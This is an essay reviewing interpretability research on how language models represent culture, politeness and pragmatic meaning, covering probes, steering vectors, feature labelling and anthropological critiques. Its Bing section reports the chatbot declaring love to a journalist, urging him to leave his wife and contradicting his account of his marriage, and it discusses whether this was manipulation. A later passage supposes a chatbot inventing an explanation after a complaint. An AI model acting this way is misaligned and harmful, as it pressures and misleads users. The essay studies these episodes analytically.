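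Questions about mythology have more definite answers. In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (August 2026), Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen tested 18 open models on 27 roles from a standard index of folklore, such as the supreme sky god. They recorded who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish, Chinese and Mesopotamian.

Three tests measured the models' knowledge. In the probe, a classifier had to identify the tradition from the model's activations at the god's name in a sentence such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god". In the selection task, the model had to pick the Greek god from all ten sky gods. In the generation task, it had to name the Greek sky god without any options.

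| Model | Probe identifies the tradition | Model selects the name | Model generates the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 74% | 25% |
| Phi-4 | 86% | 86% | 31% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 69% | 95% | 43% |
| Average of all 18 | 79% | 67% | 26% |

Guessing would score about 10% on the probe and selection tasks. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names scored 60%, so the probe's advantage over spelling alone is about 19 points. In two other measurements, the models' output changed late in the network. With the logit lens, which reads intermediate activations as words, the correct name became the top candidate only in the last 12% of layers. Patching activations between prompts about different traditions most often changed the model's preferred name when the patch was in the last quarter of the network.

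Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent cultural distinctions but lose them when they produce an answer. The evidence for a loss is weaker than the table suggests, because the probe has to identify "Greek" from "Zeus", while a model generating an answer has to produce "Zeus" from "Greek". People also find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it. Gemma-4-31B selected the right name far more often than the probe identified the tradition, so the probe does not measure everything a model knows. To show that a model suppresses a name, researchers would have to find the name in its activations while it was giving a wrong answer.

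The models also don't simply replace lesser-known gods with famous ones. When a model got all five phrasings of a question wrong, its wrong answers agreed on the first word only 1.1% of the time. The clearest case of replacement involves Roman mythology, which is itself well known. In the selection task, models chose the Greek counterpart in 49% of their errors on Roman questions, about four times the share expected if errors were spread evenly.

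Comparing answers across languages provides better evidence that models fail to produce names they have learned. Models answered each question in English and in a language associated with the tradition, such as Finnish or modern Greek. Success on one phrasing correlated at 0.57 with success on another phrasing in the same language, but at only 0.29 with success in the other language. Accepting a correct answer from either language raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over the better single language. Extra phrasings in English did not account for this gain.

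### Entangled representations or lost answers

CultureScope located the problem in overlapping representations, and the mythology study located it at the output. Chelombitko and colleagues compare the two and say that both mechanisms could exist in one model. They are right, and both could even occur in the same activations. If the average activations for Iran and Turkey were (5, 5, 1) and (5, 5, −1), their cosine similarity would be 0.96, so a method that looked for shared content would find a lot of it. But a probe could use the third number to separate the two countries perfectly.

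The studies' findings conflict more seriously on less-documented cultures. The first version of Yu and colleagues' paper suggests that models have learned too little about them, while the mythology study suggests that models have learned more than they produce. The subject matter may explain the difference. Reference works list Mesopotamian gods, but far fewer English texts describe the games that families play in Azerbaijan. A model could therefore need more training data to describe the games, but a better prompt to recall the gods.

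CulTrace suggests a way to connect the two accounts. If a model's activations first reflect a region and only later a country, its representations of neighbouring countries would overlap in the earlier layers. When the country appears late, few layers remain for retrieving an answer specific to it. The model might then give a generic answer, even though it would pick the right one from a list. Researchers could run CulTrace on the mythology questions to see whether models fail most often when the tradition appears late.

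### Culture as a process

All four studies treat a culture as something with a name and a set of correct associations. Zhou and colleagues object to this approach in *Culture is Not Trivia*. They reviewed 57 papers on culture in language technology and found that 36% used nationality to define cultures. Many of the papers listed this as a limitation, along with narrow coverage and data that cannot change as cultures do. Zhou and colleagues think these problems all arise because the field lacks a theory of culture.

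The proposed theory comes from sociocultural linguistics. On this view, people create and dispute identities as they interact. An identity can be as broad as nationality or as local as membership in a group of friends, and one person can take on several. Culture is the changing process by which people make sense of each other, so a fixed list of facts can at best record some of its results.

Zhou and colleagues take an example from Norma Mendoza-Denton's research on Latina students at a high school. Lupe asks Patricia in Spanish what she is looking at. Patricia replies in English that Lupe shouldn't even talk to her in Spanish, because her Spanish "ain't all that". Lupe is using Spanish to assert that she is Mexican, and Patricia rejects the claim. By arguing over it, they both reinforce the idea that speaking Spanish well is a sign of being Mexican. A dataset might record that Mexicans speak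 Spanish, but that fact would not explain why Patricia's reply is an insult.

Zhou and colleagues' second argument concerns datasets drawn from what people write about cultures, which typically contain statements of the form "people in group X believe Y". Calling a fizzy drink "pop" is a sign that the speaker comes from the American Midwest, whereas the statement that Midwesterners say "pop" is evidence of what people have noticed about Midwesterners. A system trained on such statements learns their writers' views and misses habits that nobody remarks on, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that it can learn only stereotypes. They add that stereotypes can outlast the conditions that produced them. For example, people still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers in terms that date from the city's industrial working class, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

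"Stereotype" here is a technical term for a form or habit that people talk about. A stereotype in this sense can still be accurate. Many Midwesterners do say "pop", for example, so the dataset would be accurate on that point.

### How far the objection applies

The argument about stereotypes applies most directly to Khanuja and colleagues' embeddings. These are learned partly from statements in CANDLE, one of the collections that Zhou and colleagues cite as an example, and GPT-4.1 wrote most of the remaining statements using CANDLE's as a model. A feature for sanctions against Russia probably reflects what English-language writers discuss more than how Russians understand their own lives. Steering with such features can put more olives into a story about Greece, and a language model may well judge the story more Greek. Khanuja and colleagues acknowledge that equating culture with country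 hides differences within countries. As they note, their method would work with other labels, but it would still learn from the same kind of statements.

CulTrace also uses CANDLE, but its other questions come from BLEnD, a hand-made set about everyday life, so stereotyping is a less serious concern. CulTrace's use of national boundaries is a bigger problem. When a decoder mentions North Africa for a question about Algeria, CulTrace treats this as a step toward the right culture. But people across North Africa share many dishes and customs, so the region may be the better answer for some questions.

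The argument about stereotypes applies less to the culture neurons, because the study's dataset includes literature, slang and conversation, where people use language instead of describing a group. However, the study equates culture with language more than the others do. Its English category has to cover speakers in Lagos, Delhi and Chicago, and Persian is spoken in Afghanistan as well as Iran. Averaging each neuron's activity over a whole collection also loses information about the situation in which each thing was said.

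Fixed answers matter less in the mythology study, which makes no claim about how people live now, but allowing only one correct answer is still a problem. The folklore index lists Thor as the supreme Norse sky god, although the researchers note that the chief sky god is Odin, so a model that answers "Odin" would get no credit. The index lets researchers compare ten traditions by fitting them all to the same list of roles, which are not necessarily the roles that mattered to the people who told the stories.

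Changing a model to match national averages can also have a drawback. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that training models to give more typical answers for a culture made their answers less diverse and pushed them towards majority views. The training worked through a small part of the activations. The models would seem improved if they were judged only by how well they matched the majority.

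### Why facts still matter

One defense of these studies is that using cultural knowledge competently requires having it. A model that has never learned what Nowruz is will misunderstand a remark about being home in time for it. Factual questions also have answers that researchers can check, so they can compare a probe, a patch and a model's output on the same question. The mythology study used 270 combinations of role and tradition instead of a larger set because the researchers could trace each answer to a source.

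Zhou and colleagues accept much of this. They say datasets of cultural facts are useful and suggest judging many systems by localization, or how well an application suits a particular group of users. For example, an agent that buys groceries should not break a customer's religious dietary laws, and an image generator should show the right currency. For such tasks, Khanuja and colleagues' steering could be valuable even if its features encode only common associations.

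Researchers can also measure more than isolated facts. *CultureScope* (2025), a different work from Yu and colleagues' *CultureScope*, includes questions about the values behind a practice and common misunderstandings of it. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether models know how widely a norm applies. When the 21 tested models erred, they mostly made norms too narrow if they had to give a single answer and too broad if they judged each culture separately. A model's knowledge of a norm is therefore hard to summarise in one score, even without considering how it uses the norm in conversation.

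The reply is convincing for facts like the date of a festival, but less so for the habits that Zhou and colleagues care about most. Speakers often follow conventions they would struggle to describe, and the experiment with Claude and the Spanish passages suggests that being able to state a convention doesn't guarantee using it.

Persian courtesy, or *taarof*, would make a good test of whether features encode cultural meaning or only facts about a culture. An Iranian taxi driver may tell a passenger that the ride is free, expecting the passenger to insist on paying. A friend giving someone a lift might say the same and mean it. Researchers could zero Namazifard and Galke's Persian neurons, then ask the model to explain *taarof* and to say what the passenger should do in each case. If the model could still explain the custom but no longer told the two situations apart, the neurons would be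 contributing to its use of the custom, not just to its knowledge that the custom exists.

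## Can one feature with one label describe a form whose meaning changes with context?

A single steering vector or feature label can go wrong when a form's meaning depends on the relationship between the people talking. An Iranian passenger who is offered a free ride has to consider who the driver is to tell whether the offer is real or a courtesy. Similarly, an honorific that shows respect to a professor can sound cold to a friend.

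### A direction that cancels out

The two Japanese window requests are a simple example of the problem. Let f be +1 for the honorific request and −1 for the plain one. Let r be +1 if the speaker is talking to her professor and −1 if she is talking to a close friend. A request is appropriate if its form matches the relation, so its appropriateness is the product fr, which is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

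| Request | Form (f) | Relation (r) | Appropriateness (f × r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honorific, to the professor | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Honorific, to the friend | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain, to the professor | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Plain, to the friend | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose that a model's activation for each request held only the two numbers (f, r). The difference of means would be

mean(appropriate) = [(1, 1) + (−1, −1)] / 2 = (0, 0)

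mean(inappropriate) = [(1, −1) + (−1, 1)] / 2 = (0, 0)

v = (0, 0) − (0, 0) = (0, 0)

Steering with this vector would do nothing at any strength.

A linear probe would also fail. It classifies a request as appropriate if w₁f + w₂r + b is above zero. Classifying both appropriate requests correctly requires w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding these gives b > 0. Classifying both inappropriate ones correctly requires w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which gives b ≤ 0. No value of b satisfies both conditions, so the probe can classify at most three of the four requests correctly. With both weights at 1 and b at −1, for example, it misclassifies only the plain request to the friend.

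Unbalanced examples can be more misleading, because they produce a vector that looks useful. If 80% of the appropriate requests are honorific ones to professors and the inappropriate ones are evenly split, v is (0.6, 0.6), which points towards honorifics and distant relationships. It would separate most of the appropriate requests from the inappropriate ones, but steering with it would push an appropriate request to a friend in the wrong direction.

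### If the model has already done the multiplication

None of this proves that a linear method must fail, because a model can compute the product before anyone reads its activations. Two units with the ReLU function are enough:

f × r = ReLU(f + r) + ReLU(−f − r) − 1

If form and relation match, one of the ReLU terms is 2 and the result is 1. If they differ, both terms are 0 and the result is −1. Once a layer adds this number to the activation, the activation is (f, r, f × r). The difference of means is then (0, 0, 2), and a probe can classify all four requests correctly.

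Models may compute many such combinations, including some with no obvious use. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) put "Alice:" or "Bob:" before statements about where cities are. Half of the statements contained "not". XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two things is true, and a mismatch between form and relation has the same pattern. In Llama-2-13B, a linear probe could detect whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. After Marks scrambled the model's weights, probes could still detect the name and the negation separately, but not the combination.

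The finding may not generalize. One reader who tried to replicate it with product reviews reached at most 75% accuracy, and stressed that the result was tentative. A probe can reach 75% without using the product of the two variables, by classifying three of the four cases correctly.

Even when the product is available, a probe may not learn it. In the small artificial network that *Compressed Computation* (2025) analyses, reading an XOR required weights of up to about 13, compared with 4 for a single feature. Researchers usually penalise large weights when they fit a probe, so the probe will tend to use the simpler feature when both fit the data, as they often do. For example, if every request in the training data is addressed to a stranger, r is always +1 and f × r is the same as f. A researcher could then report a direction for appropriateness that is actually a direction for formality,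 and discover the mistake only when she tested it on conversations between friends.

To test whether a model has computed the product, she would need equal numbers of all four cases. She would put the relationship before the request and read the activation at the request's last token. She would then train a linear probe on some relationships and wordings and test it on others. Accuracy well above 75% would mean that the product is available at that layer. A probe with a hidden layer would not work for this test, because it could compute the product itself.

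Marks's model represented a combination with no evident use, so she would also have to test whether the product affects the model's judgment. She could reverse the product along the probe's direction while leaving the directions for form and relation unchanged. If the model then classified the honorific request to the professor as rude, but still classified the wording as formal and the hearer as a professor, it would be using the product. If no probe found the product but changing either form or relation altered the model's judgment, the model would be combining them in some other way, perhaps in a later layer. Nobody appears to have published this experiment for politeness.

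### Polite words that insult

Speakers sometimes create a mismatch on purpose. In an example from *The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026), a man arrives late to meet friends at a barbecue restaurant and apologises for the traffic. One of them replies that for such a busy man to grace the place with his presence is already an enormous mark of respect. The coding above would class this reply as inappropriate because it is formal and the relationship is close. But the wording is so grand for the setting that the man looks for a reason, as Grice's account of flouting would predict, and infers that she is complaining about his lateness. A model could use the product of form and relation to detect that something is odd, but not to work out what the speaker is complaining about, or whether she is annoyed or only teasing.

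Zhang and colleagues had six models classify 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock polite. Without definitions or examples, the models got 72 to 86% right, with GPT-5.1 at 81%. With both, all six scored between 83 and 88%.

The researchers analysed the errors of one model, Kimi K2, and found that it mistook mock politeness for politeness in 8 to 10% of cases when given no definitions. These percentages are probably shares of all 100 items, because the researchers also report 28 to 31% accuracy on impolite dialogues and call it highly stable. If each category has about 33 items, Kimi mistook roughly 24 to 30% of the mock-polite dialogues for polite ones, which would be about half of all its errors. A model that relies too heavily on polite wording would tend to make this error.

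The benchmark is too small to support finer comparisons. The researchers conclude that Chinese-developed models do better than American ones, but they tested only one American model, and it beat two of the five Chinese ones when given no help. The published examples use different dialogues for each category, so a model could get some of them right from the surrounding words. Putting the same polite sentence into a sincere scene and a mocking one would prevent this and provide the pairs researchers need for activation patching.

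### Why steering helps some inputs and harms others

The window example also suggests why a steering vector might work well on one input and badly on the next. To make an inappropriate request to the professor appropriate, the speaker must move from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), a step of (2, 0). With the friend, she must move from (1, −1) to (−1, −1), a step of (−2, 0). These steps are equal and opposite, so their average is zero.

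Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), found partial cancellation of this kind in Llama 2-7B-Chat. It covers 36 behaviours, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred dollars in a week. For each behaviour, Braun computed a difference-of-means vector from 250 pairs of answers and tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions. Steering made the model favour the intended answer less on about a third of the questions overall. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%, and a vector at 50% is no more reliable than a random one.

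The failures were more common where the differences between paired activations varied more in direction. For the behaviours easiest to steer, these differences were about twice as long as their average vector. For the hardest, they were more than four times as long, because much of each difference cancelled out in the averaging.

This supports the cancellation explanation, but the evidence is correlational, as Braun acknowledges, and none of the 36 behaviours is politeness. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. Between 29 and 43% of questions still moved the wrong way, and Braun concludes that better training data probably can't solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic for pragmatic meaning, because Braun varied the prompts' instructions and examples but did not divide the data by context, such as the speaker's relation to the hearer. If two contexts call for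 opposite steps, using a separate vector for each might work even where a single vector fails.

Steering is more dependable for properties that vary less with the relationship. Readability is one example, since long words and complicated sentences make a summary hard to read whether a friend or a professor asked for it. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries by 13 models, using vectors built from 100 pairs of texts. The vectors could shift average sentiment and readability in either direction, at least until very strong steering made the models repeat themselves and invent facts. But an average can rise even if some summaries move in the wrong direction. Buchan's steering similarly looked better before he tested both sides of each topic.

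### How a feature gets its label

A single sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, too many to study by hand, so researchers usually have language models label them. In the procedure *SAEBench* (2025) describes, a model reads passages with the words that activate a feature highlighted, then writes a label explaining the feature. Such labels are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). To score the label in *SAEBench*, another model receives it with 14 new passages without highlighting, four from text that activates the feature and ten chosen at random. The model predicts which passages activate the feature, and the label's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

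A wrong label can easily pass this test. Suppose a feature responds to Japanese honorific verbs, whatever the speaker is using them for, and the first model labels it "polite language". From that label, the judge predicts that the feature will be active on the four passages with honorifics and inactive on ten random pieces of web text, so the label scores 14 out of 14, the same as the correct label, "honorific verbs".

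If we add four insults that contain honorifics and four kind requests in plain Japanese, a judge using the label "polite language" would get all eight wrong, and the score would fall to 14 out of 22, or 64%. A judge using "honorific verbs" would score 22 out of 22. Random passages rarely include such cases, so someone has to write or find them.

Other scoring methods can give very different results for the same label. In fuzzing, the judge decides whether highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a Gemma feature whose label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on the detection of whole passages. The judge recognised the right words when they were highlighted, but did not predict that the feature would be active in those passages. A label like "polite language" could produce the same gap if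 the judge accepted a highlighted honorific but rejected the insulting passage around it.

In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o describes and scores each feature in the same response, and the researchers compare its answers with those of human annotators. The comparison matters because a model that misses an insult when writing a label is likely to miss it again when scoring the label.

Scores also depend heavily on chance. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models and varied one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency with

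ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time, and values near 0 mean that a feature's score is almost no help in predicting its next one. Detection was the most stable of the four methods they tested. When they reworded the labels, its ICC was 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other. But when they drew a new random set of passages from the same collection, it fell to 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as they would by chance.

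Average scores barely changed, so a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the problem. If she chose the politeness feature whose label scored highest, that label might have come out on top only because of which passages happened to be used. Van der Ben and colleagues tested only whether scores are consistent, and a wrong label could still score consistently.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* labelled 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B, each specific to one of 15 languages. A judge used the labels to predict when each feature would be active, with a median accuracy of about 75%, where guessing would give 50%. When the judge predicted that a feature would be active, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the cases where the feature was active. The labels may have been too narrow, or the judge too cautious. The researchers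 selected features that were active in nearly every example of their language, so these scores may not carry over to a feature for one kind of honorific.

### Whose word is "politeness"?

Unlike "past tense", which describes grammar, the label "politeness" describes and evaluates how people treat each other, so a labelling model that writes it is making a metapragmatic judgment. The model learned to make such judgments from text in which people explain what honorifics are for, usually saying that they show respect. Pizziconi distinguishes this stereotype from how honorifics are actually used. The model could repeat the stereotype even if half of its highlighted passages used honorifics to snub someone.

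The language of the label matters too. *The Mask of Civility* calls its third category "mock politeness" in English, but the Chinese label in the prompts, *xujia limao*, is closer to "false politeness". A person can be falsely polite without mocking anyone, for example by agreeing to something she would rather not do. This could be what happens in one of the paper's examples, where an interviewer asks an actor who hopes to make a film whether he would play an ugly character, and he laughs and says "sure, sure". The paper classes this as mock politeness, which it defines as a kind of impoliteness, but the reply contains no obvious insult. The label alone did not specify which meaning the researchers intended, which may be one reason Kimi confused polite and mock-polite dialogues less often when it was given definitions.

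### A rating that nobody gave

Researchers who train a probe on politeness usually need people to rate the examples first. Suppose ten people rate a sentence from 1 (very rude) to 7 (very polite). Five raters from one community find it rude and give it 2, and five from another find it courteous and give it 6. The training label is the average, 4, which none of the raters gave.

A probe trained to minimise squared error will learn to predict this number. Its average squared error is 4 if it predicts 4, since every rating is two points away, and 8 if it predicts 2 or 6. It will then give the sentence about the same score as "The meeting is at three", which all ten raters might score 4 because it is neither rude nor polite. The same cancellation occurred with the window requests, where the speaker's relationship varied instead of the rater's community. The label also depends on how many raters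 are recruited from each community. With eight from the first and two from the second, it would be 2.8.

Raters disagree about politeness. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 25,042 ratings of 3,718 work emails from 506 people in the United States. Agreement was 0.43 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Black raters tended to find the same email more polite than other raters did.

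However, differences between groups can be much smaller than in the invented example. On a five-point scale, women's ratings were only 0.04 points lower than men's, so gender explains very little of the disagreement. A four-point gap between two communities over a typical sentence would be unusual, at least among Americans reading office emails. Larger gaps seem more likely between speakers of different languages or dialects, or for particular forms, such as addressing an older stranger by first name.

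Pei and Jurgens matched their raters to the US population by sex, age and race, which is better than recruiting whoever is available. But the average rating from a representative sample mostly reflects the majority. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports 135 raters from racial or ethnic minorities in this dataset and 367 from the majority. With an average of 6.7 ratings per email, fewer than two would typically come from minority raters.

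Using a language model as the judge does not avoid the problem, because even a judge that matched the average human rating perfectly would give the disputed sentence a 4. In the study of slang in three languages, the automated judge was a fair but imperfect substitute for human raters, and its formality scores correlated with theirs at 0.62.

### What better directions and labels would cost

The most direct way to fix a misleading direction is to vary the context in the training data and compute separate vectors where the meaning changes. This soon requires a lot of data. Braun found that about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector for most behaviours. Three yes-or-no features of context, such as whether the speaker is close to the hearer, joking, or quoting someone, produce eight combinations, which require about 1,200 pairs. Each further feature doubles the number. A more flexible intervention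 could learn different steps for different contexts from one dataset, but Braun warns that flexible methods can fit a small training set well and then fail on new examples.

Prompting can supply some of the missing context. Braun and colleagues controlled their summaries best when they combined a steering vector with a prompt. This is a good practical solution but a less satisfactory explanation, because if a model becomes more tactful when given both a vector and the instruction "you are writing to your professor", the instruction may have caused most of the change.

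Better labels would state conditions, for example "honorific verbs, respectful to superiors but often distant or mocking between friends". They would also have to pass tests with near misses, such as honorific insults. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an AI agent generates, refines and ranks hypotheses about a feature. An agent like this could write the near misses, but it would probably overlook the same kinds of mockery as other models. Speakers of the language would therefore still need to check its examples.

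Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a list of details that every study should report. Repeating the scoring is affordable for a few features but expensive for a whole autoencoder. Labelling the 540 language-specific features cost about $50, or roughly nine cents each. At that rate, a single pass over an autoencoder with 131,072 features would cost about $12,000.

Researchers can keep each group's ratings separate and train a probe to predict the spread of ratings instead of the average. Pei and Jurgens paid $12 an hour, and raters in their similar task on offensive comments typically took 13 minutes for 50 items, or about five cents per rating. At that rate, paying for ten ratings from each of five communities for all 3,718 emails would cost nearly $10,000. Finding enough raters in small communities would be harder than paying them. The researchers would also have to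 decide which communities to separate, even though a rater may belong to several and treat the same phrase differently at work and at home.

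## Is the meaning inside the model at all?

A politeness rating records how someone judges a sentence that a researcher shows them. In conversation, what a sentence does also depends on how the hearer responds, which scholars of language call uptake. If a man teases a colleague about a haircut, he has made a joke if the colleague laughs, but he may have to apologise for an insult if the colleague goes quiet, even though his words and tone were the same. If uptake determines what words mean socially, researchers could describe a model's activations completely and still not know what its words meant to the people who read them.

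### Cultural interpretability

Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2025) are more hopeful. *Toward cultural interpretability*, the most explicit attempt to join anthropology to interpretability research, proposes a field in which linguistic anthropologists and interpretability researchers would work together. They argue that a chatbot can hold an open-ended conversation that suits its context only because it has learned the relationship between language and culture. On this view, a model represents communicative competence, Hymes's term for knowing both the grammar of a language and how to use it. Anthropologists could study these representations to learn about the relationship between language and culture, and developers could use the findings to make models work better for people who speak in different ways.

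The proposal has three axes. Relativity concerns how far speakers of different languages divide up the world differently. The slang experiments in English, Hebrew and Russian are relevant to this because Gemma shared part of its representation of informality between languages, perhaps in an English-centred form. Variation concerns differences among speakers of one language. For example, models tend to "correct" African American English. Indexicality matters when, for example, a model has to work out whose respect an honorific shows inside a quotation.

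Researchers can probably learn more about some axes than others from activations alone. They can compare a model's representations of "give" in Japanese and English without asking how a particular listener responded. But what an indexical form points to can change during the conversation. Jones and colleagues themselves write that users and chatbots "coproduce" meaning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the meaning is already in the model.

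### A refusal, a repair and a quarrel

Their main example is a roughly two-hour conversation in February 2023 between Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, and a new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The chatbot, internally codenamed Sydney, said it loved Roose and told him to leave his wife. The newspaper published the transcript.

Jones and colleagues read the transcript much as they would a conversation between people. They identify a refusal softened by an apology, a rejected repair, and repetition used as argument. Conversation analysts use "repair" to mean how people deal with trouble in talk, such as a mishearing or a wrong name.

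The opening lines show how the first two can work. Roose says he understands that the chatbot's name is Sydney, and the chatbot corrects him by introducing itself as Bing. He persists and asks whether its internal codename is Sydney. The chatbot apologizes and says it cannot disclose that information. People also often refuse with an apology and a reason when a bare "no" would sound hostile.

Much later, Roose says that he is happily married, that he and his wife love each other, and that they just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. The chatbot answers that he is not happily married, that they do not love each other, and that the dinner was boring. It repeats the structure of each of his statements but reverses the content, as people sometimes do when they quarrel.

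A system that had learned only grammar would not do any of this. But the conversation is odd evidence for communicative competence, which includes knowing what is appropriate, because the chatbot argued fluently in a situation where almost nobody would have started the argument. It may have been following the conventions of a different situation. Roose had asked it earlier about its "shadow self", an idea from the psychologist Carl Jung, and its later declarations would have suited a confession or a melodrama. Gershon (2023) describes chatbots as genre machines, which people ask to write in a given style or to talk like a character such as Voldemort. A genre machine could argue well without detecting that its reader had not agreed to take part.

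We can't tell from the transcript which explanation is right. The chatbot may have copied Roose's sentences and inserted a negation, represented the exchange as an argument, or continued the character of a jealous lover that its earlier replies had established. Jones and colleagues did not inspect any activations, and they call their account of the model's pathways "conjectural". Their example shows what a model has to be able to do, but not that it does this by representing relations between language and culture. Similarly, Grice's account of how a hearer reasons doesn't show that a model reasons that way.

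### The argument from interaction

Even a researcher with full access to the chatbot's activations would face an objection from linguistic anthropology, which starts from the claim that speakers don't decide alone what their words do. Silverstein's law student, who keeps asking where the social work student "came from", may be playing at one-upmanship, but if the social work student answers as though they were only getting acquainted, the exchange may become that instead. The anthropologist Elinor Ochs, on whom Jones and colleagues also draw, treats speaking as a kind of experience that unfolds over time, as well as a way of describing experience. On this view, the meaning of a turn is still developing after the speaker has finished it.

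The second step is that later events can change what an earlier utterance did. *Is Language Social Action?* (Castelle, 2026) takes this idea from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, for whom actions are "inherently open to redefinition" by what people do later. For example, Roose's conversation was a private exchange with a search engine while he was typing. After publication, readers took it as evidence that such chatbots were unsafe. Sydney's declaration of love became part of a case for restricting it, and within days Microsoft limited how long people could talk to Bing in one session.

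The third step concerns what activations contain. It can be written as two functions:

h = f(c)

m = g(c, r)

For a given model, the same conversation, up to and including the model's utterance, always produces the same activations. But the utterance's social meaning may also depend on what the participants do next. If two possible responses would give the utterance different meanings, every activation computed so far is the same in both cases, so no probe or autoencoder applied to those activations could tell the two meanings apart.

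Anthropologists have observed this kind of dependence on uptake with chatbots. *Language Machines*, a 2026 special issue of the *Journal of Linguistic Anthropology*, applies the field's methods to language models. In its introduction, Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun (2026) argue that linguistic anthropologists had neglected such technologies, and call for studies of how people interact with them and what people believe about their language.

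*Nonhuman situational enmeshments* (2026), published in the same volume of the journal, used video recordings of people interacting with ChatGPT. The participants alternated between treating the model as a human-like conversation partner and treating its output as a fixed document, depending on how they timed their actions around it. People can therefore treat an apology on the screen as a turn to answer at one moment and as a text to discuss with a colleague the next, with no change in the model.

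Birhane and McGann (2024) go further in *Large Models of What?*, rejecting the assumption that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential characteristics a model could capture. They argue from the enactive approach in cognitive science, which treats language as something people do together, with their bodies and with something at stake. On this view, a better probe would not help, because the model never had the whole of the language to represent. But even if a model has learned only part of how people use apologies, an interpretability researcher could still ask what that part is.

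### What a speaker's side can explain

The argument from interaction also applies to people. If the same joke can succeed or offend depending on the colleague's reaction, a complete description of the joker's brain just after he spoke would not include the outcome. Nobody concludes from this that psychologists cannot study how people speak.

In one kind of psycholinguistic experiment, a speaker tells a partner which object to pick up. If there are two candles on the table, she usually says "the small candle". The experimenter hides the larger candle from the partner but not from the speaker, and checks whether she still says "small". This shows how much her wording depends on what her partner can see. The experimenter can learn this without finding out whether the partner thought her tone was friendly.

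Interpretability could likewise aim to explain how the model's contribution depends on the context, and which internal steps carry that dependence. For Bing's refusal, researchers could replace Roose with a Microsoft engineer, or the codename with a harmless fact, and see when the apology disappears. They could then patch activations between the versions to find which internal steps carry the difference. How Roose interpreted the apology would be a separate question.

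This reply is strong, and it is stronger because a language model reads both sides of a conversation. Once Roose has typed his answer, activations from that point on can reflect how he took the previous turn, though they will still miss anything he does not type. Castelle mentions a useful distinction by the anthropologist Paul Kockelman, who calls the surrounding words "co-text" and keeps "context" for the wider situation. Bing had three sentences of co-text about Roose's marriage and no other access to it.

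A model can also predict uptake before it happens. Suppose researchers have an open model write 100 possible user replies to each of two endings to the same dialogue, a blunt refusal and an apologetic one. If 40 of the replies to the blunt refusal are annoyed and only 15 of the replies to the apologetic one are, the model has learned something about how people respond. The researchers could look for this prediction in the activations at the end of each refusal, then change it and see whether the model becomes less likely to apologise. This could show that the model's wording depends on an expected r, though it would not recover the actual r in the formula.

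Uptake, meaning how the hearer takes a remark, also can't settle meaning alone. People say "that's not what I meant", and hearers often accept the correction, which would make no sense if their first reaction were final. When a user complains about a remark and the chatbot says it was only joking, researchers could check whether its activations before the complaint distinguished the remark from a sincere one. If they did not, the chatbot probably made up the explanation in response to the complaint. The user might still accept it and continue the relationship on that basis, but would have been misinformed about the earlier remark.

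The reply is weaker on the choice of what to explain. Researchers who ask why the model "softened its refusal" already rely on categories that come from studying how people respond to each other. It is harder to record whether an apology softened anything than whether the speaker in the psycholinguistic experiment said "small". A researcher who defines softening as the presence of "sorry" will also count an icy "sorry, no". The fifth test for a claimed representation, that it matches a distinction speakers recognise, therefore depends on evidence from interaction.

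### Both arguments and the Valentine's Day dinner

Bing's reply about the dinner is a good place to compare the two positions, because people have asked several different questions about it.

| Question about the reply | Evidence that would help to answer it |
|---|---|
| Why does it repeat the pattern of Roose's sentences? | Disabling components that copy earlier text, to see whether the pattern disappears |
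| Why does it contradict him instead of congratulating him? | Removing the earlier declarations of love, then patching activations between the two versions |
| Did the model expect him to object? | Predictions of his next turn, and a test of whether the reply depends on them |
| Was it a threat, a joke or a malfunction? | What Roose and later readers did in response |

The first three questions are about the model's contribution, and researchers could in principle answer them by examining its activations. But outside researchers could not examine Bing's model, and running the transcript through an open model would explain only the open model's continuations.

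The objection is right about the last question. Roose wrote that the conversation had left him deeply unsettled. An engineer might have reported the same reply as a fault, and a reader looking for amusement might have found it funny. The same activations could have produced the text for all three readers.

People who hold the two positions can agree on all of this and still disagree about words such as "manipulative". Suppose researchers found that the model represented Roose as reluctant and predicted that contradicting him would weaken his resistance, and that erasing this prediction made the model contradict him less often. An interpretability researcher could reasonably say that this was manipulation found inside the model.

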